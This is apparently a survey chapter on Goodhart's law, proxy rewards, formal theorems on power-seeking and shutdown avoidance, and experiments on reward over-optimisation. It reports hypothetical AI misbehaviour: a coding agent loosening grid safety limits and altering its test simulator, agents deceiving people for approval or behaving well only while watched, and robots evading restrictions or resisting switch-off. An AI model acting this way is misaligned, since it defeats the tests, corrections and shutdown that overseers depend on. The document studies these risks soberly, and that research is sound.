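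El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a proxy too much is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy has very large errors (the tail of its error distribution). *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, has a similar result for a proxy that equals the true value plus an unrelated error. Even very hard optimisation does no damage if large errors are rare enough.

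A reviewer of the post objected that the error is probably related to the true value, because people worry about proxies that work in ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are unrelated, and its results are quite different. In one of its cases, making large errors rarer causes the true goal to deteriorate faster under optimisation, so a proxy that seldom makes large errors is not necessarily safe.

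Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, because measuring a proxy's error would require a formula for the true goal, and nobody has one. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want to limit how far developers optimise such systems. They are right that the turning point is hard to locate, but not knowing the size of the error is no evidence that it is large. They expect a large error because it can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain, which is plausible but unproven.

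Even a small, constant error can be serious if it rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that has to pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real target. A delivery robot, for instance, needs a charged battery. Suppose the proxy gives it 100 points for each delivery but also 5 points for every minute it sits on the charger with a full battery. If each delivery takes 50 minutes, deliveries earn only 2 points a minute, so a robot that maximises its average score will never leave the charger. A reward for holding money or computing power could produce a more worrying version of this error, because an agent can keep acquiring more of those.

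### How much a designer would have to say

Using a flawed proxy does not necessarily end badly. Researchers call a proxy "hackable" if it ever ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the agent's behaviour will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and developers can usually fix them once they notice.

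Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define catastrophe directly and calculate how much information a designer must give an agent to prevent it. Their model has a set of possible outcomes and a set of policies, which are complete ways of behaving. The environment determines $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$. The true reward $r^*(o)$ is a number between −1 and 1 for how much the designer wants that outcome. The agent doesn't know $r^*$. It has a proxy reward $\hat{r}$, knows the environment perfectly, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward:

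$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o)$$

Marklund and colleagues call both rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it. They judge the agent's performance against two levels of true reward and a threshold between them.

| Level | Definition | Example from an electricity grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contemporary value, $V_0$ | The best expected true reward from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes | People run the grid as they do now, and the agent achieves nothing |
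| Safety threshold, $V^\dagger$ | The level below which performance counts as catastrophic | A minimum standard somewhere between the other two |
| Primordial value, $\bar{V}$ | The best expected true reward from expertly maximising a goal that contains no information about the designer's wishes | A superintelligent agent reorganises the grid to suit an arbitrary goal |

In this model, incompetent systems are safe. An untrained humanoid robot that moves its joints at random falls over and stays there, and a coding agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change to the grid's software accepted. But a very capable coding agent whose proxy counts power cuts and passed safety tests can improve its score by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then altering the simulator that runs the tests. These changes increase the risk of a disastrous blackout.

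Marklund and colleagues build this contrast into the model by assuming a large gap between the contemporary and primordial values. They don't prove that random behaviour is safe in the real world. Random behaviour is probably safe for a robot on an office floor or a coding agent whose work people review, but random steering in a moving car is not. The assumption suits systems that need skill to have any effect, and is weaker for systems that can already affect a lot without it.

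The amount of information in the proxy about the true reward is their mutual information, $I(r^*; \hat{r})$, measured in bits. If a designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, such as a file of human choices between outcomes, and the agent works out the proxy from it, the message must contain at least that many bits. According to the main theorem, an agent whose expected true reward reaches the safety threshold must have a proxy with

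$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar{V} + \tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of true reward in the primordial case, and the threshold $V^\dagger$ must be at least $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$. The function $d(x \,\|\, y) = x \log_2 \frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities.

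A shopping list illustrates the two factors. Someone sends a shopper to an unfamiliar market for wild mushrooms, most kinds of which are poisonous. Each kind is on sale only one day in a hundred, so the list has to name about a hundred safe kinds before the shopper can expect to find one of them, and this number is the factor $1/p$. The other factor is related to the information needed to pick out one safe kind from all the poisonous ones. If the list is too short, the shopper will often buy an unlisted kind, which will probably be poisonous, but a shopper who can't find the market will buy nothing and do no harm.

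The bound can be trivial or enormous. Suppose one outcome in 250,000 is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the threshold is 0.5, which makes the second factor about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the text of one novel. If the chance is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures for a coding agent, whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either factor for a real system.

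If its assumptions hold, the theorem connects risk to the complexity of both goals and environments. Specifying a safe goal takes more information when acceptable outcomes are rare and when the designer cannot predict which of them will be possible.

### Learning from similar cases

One of those assumptions is that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so you can't learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's. Human preferences plainly aren't like this. Anyone who knows that a city-wide blackout on Monday is bad can infer that one on Tuesday would be too. Similarly, the mushroom shopper wouldn't need a list of a hundred names if a single rule, such as "buy only from licensed sellers", covered them all.

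Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem for outcomes that fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, except that $p$ is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of attaining at least one is no higher than the chance of attaining any particular one.

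But the bound can fall sharply if the outcomes in a group become possible in different circumstances. If a group has 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, so the factor $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. "A year without a serious blackout" is a group of outcomes that a grid operator can reach in many ways. How much information a safe goal needs therefore depends largely on how well a system generalises from what people have told it, which may improve with capability.

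The theorems also assume that what the designer values is independent of what the environment makes attainable. But people form many of their preferences around things they already know are possible, such as a warm house or reliable electricity. This gives a designer some information about which safe outcomes to list first.

### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues' third result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that starts with policies chosen without information and moves only part of the way towards those with high proxy rewards. A number $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. If two policies start out equally likely and have proxy rewards of 1 and 0, the agent chooses the first 50 per cent of the time when $\lambda = 0$, 73 per cent when $\lambda = 1$, and more than 99.99 per cent when $\lambda = 10$.

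According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive level of pressure give a better expected result than the contemporary value. The theorem requires that the sets of outcomes and policies be finite, and that policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent sometimes differ in their true results. It holds because a little pressure towards a proxy that is even slightly related to the true reward is slightly better than no pressure.

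This agrees with the example of the town, where moderate optimisation helped and heavy optimisation did harm. However, the guarantee doesn't cover every proxy, the gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure. A company that kept increasing the pressure while results improved might go past the best point before it noticed, particularly if the damage took time to appear. Still, the result contradicts the idea that every increase in capability makes an agent with a flawed goal more dangerous.

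### How real training differs from the models

Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Their definition of a proxy is broad enough to include a formula written by hand, a network trained on human judgements, or a mixture of the two, but real training violates several of their other assumptions.

First, developers don't have to fix the goal before the agent learns about the world. They can watch the agent, correct it and retrain it, while the agent can ask about cases it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on updating goals in this way, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends on it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, warn that the correction process can become a target too. An agent that developers continually train on human approval may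 effectively be maximising approval over the long term, and deceiving people is one way to get it.

Rewards also don't have to depend on outcomes alone. Language models, for example, first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and this training scores each prediction itself rather than its consequences. Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't cover such objectives. But imitation works best for things people already know how to do. A designer who wants a cure for cancer may have to reward the cure itself, so the most valuable uses of AI give developers a reason to use the kind of objective that the theorems do cover.

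No trained system maximises its objective perfectly. Maier and colleagues describe three sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. A network trained to recognise insects from ordinary photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when an insect is on a plate. Modern systems also go through several stages of training with partly conflicting objectives.

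The theorems apply less directly to systems with these imperfections, because they assume an agent that maximises a proxy exactly. The imperfections don't make a system safe, since what it pursues may be even further from the designer's intention than the proxy was. Marklund and colleagues accept that a system whose training has ended is not explicitly maximising anything, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. Developers commonly stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Both practices resemble the moderate pressure in Goldilocks' Law. Experimenters have measured what happens to trained models when that pressure increases.

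### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

None of these models contains anything that clearly corresponds to human extinction. Marklund and colleagues define "catastrophe" as any performance below a threshold, which for the electricity grid would include a terrible blackout from which people could recover. Kovarik and colleagues use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that practically any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but they don't take a position on whether it is true.

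This is the *weak* form of the law, because it concerns only what happens in the limit. A *quantitative* form would specify how much optimisation causes a disaster and how that amount depends on the goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that overlaps with the paper, points out that someone could accept the weak law and still be sceptical about AI risk, because that much optimisation may be unreachable.

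A quantitative law would need to distinguish at least three points: where further optimisation starts to do harm, where the result becomes worse than doing nothing, and where everyone dies. In the town, the first comes at 7 hectares of allotments, the second comes at about 9.9, and the third never comes. If the points are far apart in reality, people will have warnings and time to correct their mistakes. If they are close together, a system might seem increasingly useful until shortly before a catastrophe.

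### What a model would have to contain

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice expects her rocket to reach the Moon because it is pointed straight at the Moon. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A crude model can settle Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in it. More generally, a model can show that an argument fails only if it includes whatever the argument depends on.

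The argument for the weak law has four steps, most of which also appear in the verbal argument: people can't specify their values perfectly, an agent with a mistaken goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings for resources, enough disruption would kill everyone, and a sufficiently powerful agent would bypass any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step and add two general ones. Five of the six conditions are necessary for an informative model, and the last makes a rigorous proof possible.

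| Condition | Example that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model | A world with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of objects that do nothing |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game whose worst outcome is a crash |
| The agent has at least one realistic way round restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
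| Its builders tried to make it reasonably accurate | Chess as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
| Excellent experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | The real world |

For the fourth condition, they imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody outside to act for it, build a second robot without that order, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. A model that treats the circle as an unbreakable rule would make the robot look safe, but only because the model's builders had ruled out the danger in advance.

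The town-and-woodland model is easy to solve, but it fails several of the other conditions because it treats allotments and woodland as basic quantities, nobody in it can die, and the robot has no restrictions to evade. Marklund and colleagues' model can include an outcome labelled "extinction", but its outcomes have no internal parts, so it cannot represent how an agent would dismantle anything.

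### Missing proofs

Each condition makes a model more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that any model that meets all the necessary conditions may be too complicated to solve, so the danger could be real but undetectable with current scientific methods. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* goes a little further and conjectures that the extinction-level law is false in every reasonably accurate environment that is simple enough to analyse formally, even if it is true of the real world.

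Mathematical models of this kind don't prove that AI will destroy humanity. A theorem about unlimited losses in a simple world shows that a mechanism is logically possible, but not that it operates in a world with governments, rival systems and physical obstacles. A modeller can also make the losses as large as they like by choosing suitable assumptions, such as a very low minimum value for an attribute left out of the goal.

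The same point counts against people who are reassured by the lack of a proof. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that if it were real, researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of proving it by now. The lack of a proof should then reduce the sceptic's estimate to about 2 per cent. But if researchers would have had only a 1 per cent chance of proving a real danger, the estimate should fall only to 9.9 per cent.

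Nobody has proved that informative models are unsolvable. Kovarik and colleagues derived their conditions from one version of the argument, and although they expect similar conditions to apply to other versions, somebody may find a simpler model that captures what matters. The limit on what experts can solve also changes over time. In the rocket story, for example, Alice and Bob may live before the invention of calculus. A model that nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments, since researchers can put an agent into it and observe what happens.

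Kovarik and colleagues also accept that researchers could divide the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. For example, mathematicians have used small artificial worlds to examine whether most goals would give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

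## Mathematical models of power-seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom supported instrumental convergence mainly with examples, such as a robot that can't play chess while it is off. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to prove how many goals give an agent a reason to stay on and keep its options open. Most of their models assume almost nothing about the goal, unlike the models of omitted values, which start from a goal with a known flaw.

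### States, actions and rewards

The best-known proofs use a Markov decision process. As in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent chooses actions and collects numerical rewards. Its actions move it between states, the situations it can be in, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues fixed the environment and varied the reward function. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or switch off permanently. It can't leave a room once it is inside. The right-hand room has two places where it can settle, and the left-hand room has only one. The researchers proved that going right is optimal under more reward functions than going left, and that agents that maximise their long-run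 average reward tend to avoid switching off.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so saying that "more" of them favour one action than another requires a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, swap its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth 10 points in two of the six possible orders, so surviving is better in the other four.

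The proofs require that the larger set of options contain a copy of the smaller one after some relabelling of states. Buildings with several similar rooms often have this symmetry, but irregular random events can destroy it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

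$R$ is a reward function drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent could collect under it, starting from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the state it is already in, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

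This is a thin notion of power, since an agent in the right-hand room doesn't control anybody. The action that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. In another small environment, Turner and colleagues compare a state with a power of 3/4 to one with a power of 2/3, and heading for the lower-power state is optimal twice as often.

### The chance that switch-off is best

The simplest case needs only a fraction. Suppose that a patient agent has to finish in one of $n + 1$ end states, one of which is switch-off, and that each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The chance that switch-off is optimal is then

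$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With three alternatives to switch-off, this is 25 per cent. With ninety-nine, it is 1 per cent.

These models connect existential risk to the complexity of the environment. A robot has more chances of finding something better than being switched off if its building has ninety-nine rooms instead of three. Turner and colleagues conjectured that more complex environments strengthen the incentive to seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this. If one choice leads to 500 copies of the options that another offers, the first choice is better under at least 500 times as many reward functions as the second, or about 99.8 per cent of those that favour one or the other.

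The calculation doesn't require a complex goal. A reward of 1 for one end state and 0 for all the others is about as simple as a goal can be. An environment with a hundred end states has a hundred such goals, and ninety-nine of them give the agent a reason to stay on. Adding criteria to the goal doesn't change this fraction, as long as every end state remains equally likely to have the highest reward.

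Extra options give an agent a reason to stay on only if it plans far enough ahead to reach them. In the example with two rooms, an agent that cares only about the next state is equally likely to favour left, right or off, because it ignores what lies further inside the rooms.

### Agents that fall short of the optimum

No real system is optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. More precisely, for each version of the goal that leads the agent to favour switch-off, there must be $n$ ways of swapping the goal's numbers that lead it to favour staying on, and no two swaps may produce the same new version. Staying on is then at least as likely as switch-off under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the versions, or three-quarters when $n = 3$.

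Many imperfect agents meet this condition, including an agent that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes errs, and a "satisficer", which picks at random among all outcomes at or above some threshold. If Pac-Man accepts anything worth at least 3 points, he certainly survives in the two orders that give death 0 points and has an even chance in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. Even an agent that tries to get the lowest score survives in four of the six orders, because death is the worst outcome in only two.

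An agent that chooses at random among four end states, one of which is being switched off, also avoids switch-off three times out of four. The tendency therefore comes from the number of alternatives and is not a sign of intelligence, and the proof applies to both random and highly intelligent agents.

The condition excludes agents that can't be retargeted, such as a Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever its goal is. The result also depends on whether the goal scores outcomes or actions. Suppose a game character has five moves and four of them are fatal. If its goal scores where it ends up, and most of the places it could end up require it to be alive, it will usually make the safe move. But if its goal scores each move, a fatal one will have the highest score 80 per cent of the time. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second type of agent less worrying and less useful.

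### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that people should treat them as a random draw, but finds that this biases the agent's choices much less than the argument for existential risk requires. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes too much time and may fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

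In Gallow's model, the agent has a separate, randomly chosen strength of desire for each complete way the world could turn out. In any one-off decision between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either, however different their consequences are. This is consistent with the 25 per cent chance that switch-off is the best of four end states, because the chance that the agent prefers staying on depends on whether it can later choose among the other three. If it can, it prefers staying on 75 per cent of the time, but if staying on leads to one of the three at random, the chance is even.

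Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that allow more choices later. The second is towards keeping the same desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this. The third is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, while two others could each lead to any of four results with equal probability. If the strengths of desire follow a bell curve, the agent picks the act with the certain result about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. This bias is small, and it needn't favour survival, because keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down.

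Gallow also proves that in a one-off decision between three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can be more likely than not. A bias towards acts that leave more choices later could be stronger, but it isn't the same as a bias towards power over people. For example, a robot that seizes a warehouse may end up with fewer choices than one that hands over the keys, because it may have to spend all its time defending the warehouse when it could have been offered ten different jobs.

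A critic objected online that none of Gallow's models included actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove results about every possible decision, and asked anyone who rejected the random distribution to propose a replacement.

That challenge is fair, but there is a case for a different distribution, because goals that people can describe usually have more structure than the desires in Gallow's model. In the model, how strongly an agent wants one world is independent of how strongly it wants a nearly identical one. An agent that wants to calculate pi, by contrast, ranks worlds only by the number of digits calculated, and extra computers help with that in many different worlds. Defenders of instrumental convergence can therefore argue that such goals give agents reason to acquire resources more often than random desires do. But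 they then have to say something about which goals AI systems will have, and the original thesis was attractive because it seemed to hold whatever those goals were.

### When power is worth having for almost any goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. It measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If a position extends an agent's abilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, agents with almost any goal will prefer it and will give something up or take some risk to reach it.

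Real choices rarely work like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

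| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (three outcomes are good) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent chooses A and the hard-to-please agent chooses B, so predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is choosing. Calling one position more powerful doesn't help with that prediction.

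Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a lot about agents with a good chance of near-total control, but may predict little about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want.

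This supports the threshold reading of the claim about risk, because an agent needs a large lead over its rivals before near-total control becomes realistic. Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, without claiming that real AI systems will have random goals.

### From open options to disempowered humans

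An agent can keep its options open without harming anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs the far stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some aim so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because they care about other things too.

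Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking power takes power from others. Thorstad adds that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument about resisting shutdown. Self-preservation may be useful in most situations, but the argument has to cover the particular situations in which resistance would cause a catastrophe.

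Tarsney offers a partial reply. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, every one of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. This is the situation of an AI system that people try to correct. If the system succeeded, people would lose some power, though not necessarily all of it or permanently.

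Thorstad also tests the counting argument with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single off state with a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If there are 99 end states in the outside world and 9,900 in Dreamland, and each is equally likely to be the best, the agent enters Dreamland 99 per cent of the time. Either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and wouldn't count them separately.

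The second answer is surely right, but it weakens the original calculation. Ninety-nine rooms count as ninety-nine alternatives to switch-off only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. If the agent values all the rooms equally, there is only one alternative, and the chance that switch-off is best rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A defender can plausibly reply that most useful goals are about the outside world and so distinguish real states more finely than dreams, but this also assumes something about what the agent wants.

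### Goals that come from training

Developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some versions of it much more likely than others. Thorstad compares this to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values the person places on these outcomes produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more possible criminals. But the extra options don't make a decent person any more likely to have become a criminal.

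Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that training leaves many goals open. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a depot and then send it to an unfamiliar city. Its behaviour in the depot fits any goal that would have made the same actions optimal there, whatever rewards that goal assigns to places in the city. If being switched off is one of the new states and the robot can reach $n$ others that it can keep revisiting, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training favour staying on.

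Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof requires. Training must give the robot a goal, chosen at random from all the goals that fit its training. The robot must be patient and unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Rewards can't be negative, because if every place in the city carried a penalty, the robot might do best to switch off at once to stop the penalties. Being switched off must also be new to the robot, so the proof doesn't cover one that its developers regularly switched off during training.

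The random choice is the hardest of these to accept. Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but that goal was orderly and closely resembled the right one. Assigning rewards at random to unfamiliar screens would be very unlikely to produce such purposeful behavior.

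*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reply that doesn't depend on random goals. A system with harmful goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would reward that good behaviour and so strengthen the harmful goals behind it. The argument describes a causal mechanism but doesn't prove a theorem, and it applies only to a system that already has such goals and understands its situation. Thorstad instead expects systems to have fewer badly mistaken goals as they become more capable and learn from a wider range of environments.

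It is also uncertain whether trained systems pursue their rewards at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the relevance of the theorems, but notes Turner's argument that reward isn't what trained systems optimise. The paper leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

### Growth with options and growth with capability

The environment determines how many options exist, but an agent can use only the ones it can find and reach. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a learning algorithm that never got out of the first room of the difficult adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so changing the rewards could probably send it to many different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally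 easier to retarget, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

Turner and colleagues also calculate how an agent's power changes as it learns about an environment with five end states. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reliably reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. Learning can also change which direction gives the agent more power. Two of the end states are on the left and three are on the right, but two of those on the right are extremely hard to find. The agent has more power if it goes left until it learns about those two, after which it has more power if it goes right.

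The same reasoning applies to switch-off. An agent that can find only three of ninety-nine alternatives will judge switch-off to be best 25 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for an agent that can find them all. In this model, greater capability makes an agent more likely to want to stay on, but the effect soon levels off. Increasing the number of alternatives it can find from ninety-nine to 999 lowers the chance that switch-off is best by only 0.9 percentage points. Beyond that point, extra capability matters mainly because it helps the agent get what it wants. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random, since only the first driver is heading somewhere in particular.

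The theorems therefore tie the incentive to avoid switch-off much more firmly to a system's number of options than to its capability. They prove that when goals are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, switch-off is less likely to be the best choice for a system with more usable options. Greater capability affects this result only if it adds usable options. The calculations also assume that the spread of goals stays fixed as capability rises, but training a more capable system may well change its goals. If the new goals are closer to what people want, the system could have far more options than its predecessor and still be more willing to let people switch it off.

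## Experiments on whether more capable models exploit wrong goals more

Researchers have run experiments on whether more capable systems exploit flawed goals more, because theorems can't establish how training changes a system's goals as it grows more capable. In 2022, researchers mostly enlarged one kind of model and kept everything else the same. Since 2025, they have mostly given the same test to models from several companies, and the results have been much more mixed.

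### Larger networks with a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxy rewards across four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured something similar to the real aim, and others covered only part of the area that mattered. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

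In one traffic simulation, the network controls a car joining a motorway. The true reward favours short journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway no longer had to brake and the average speed rose. The average journey took longer, however, because the stopped car never finished its journey.

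Larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly when networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this, which fits the threshold reading of the claim about risk.

The other four proxies caused no such harm. One of them rewarded the *Riverraid* plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the real game too.

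Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, such as longer training and finer control. With a different *Riverraid* proxy, the true reward rose early in training and then fell. Each network could do only one task, so the experiments are about finding loopholes in a reward, not about general intelligence.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a prediction too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It supplied the "gold" score and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million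 to 3 billion parameters.

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score then follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors undo the gain. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

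If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers to choose from. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to earn more reward, the best fit was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits training methods with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the best stopping point depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

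Gao and colleagues compared a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion and found that size made little difference to how much the model exploited its proxy reward. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Larger proxy reward models and more data both led to better gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes of language model, however, and both already gave sensible answers before optimisation, unlike Pan and colleagues' networks, which had to discover a strategy from scratch.

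### Stated wishes for power and survival

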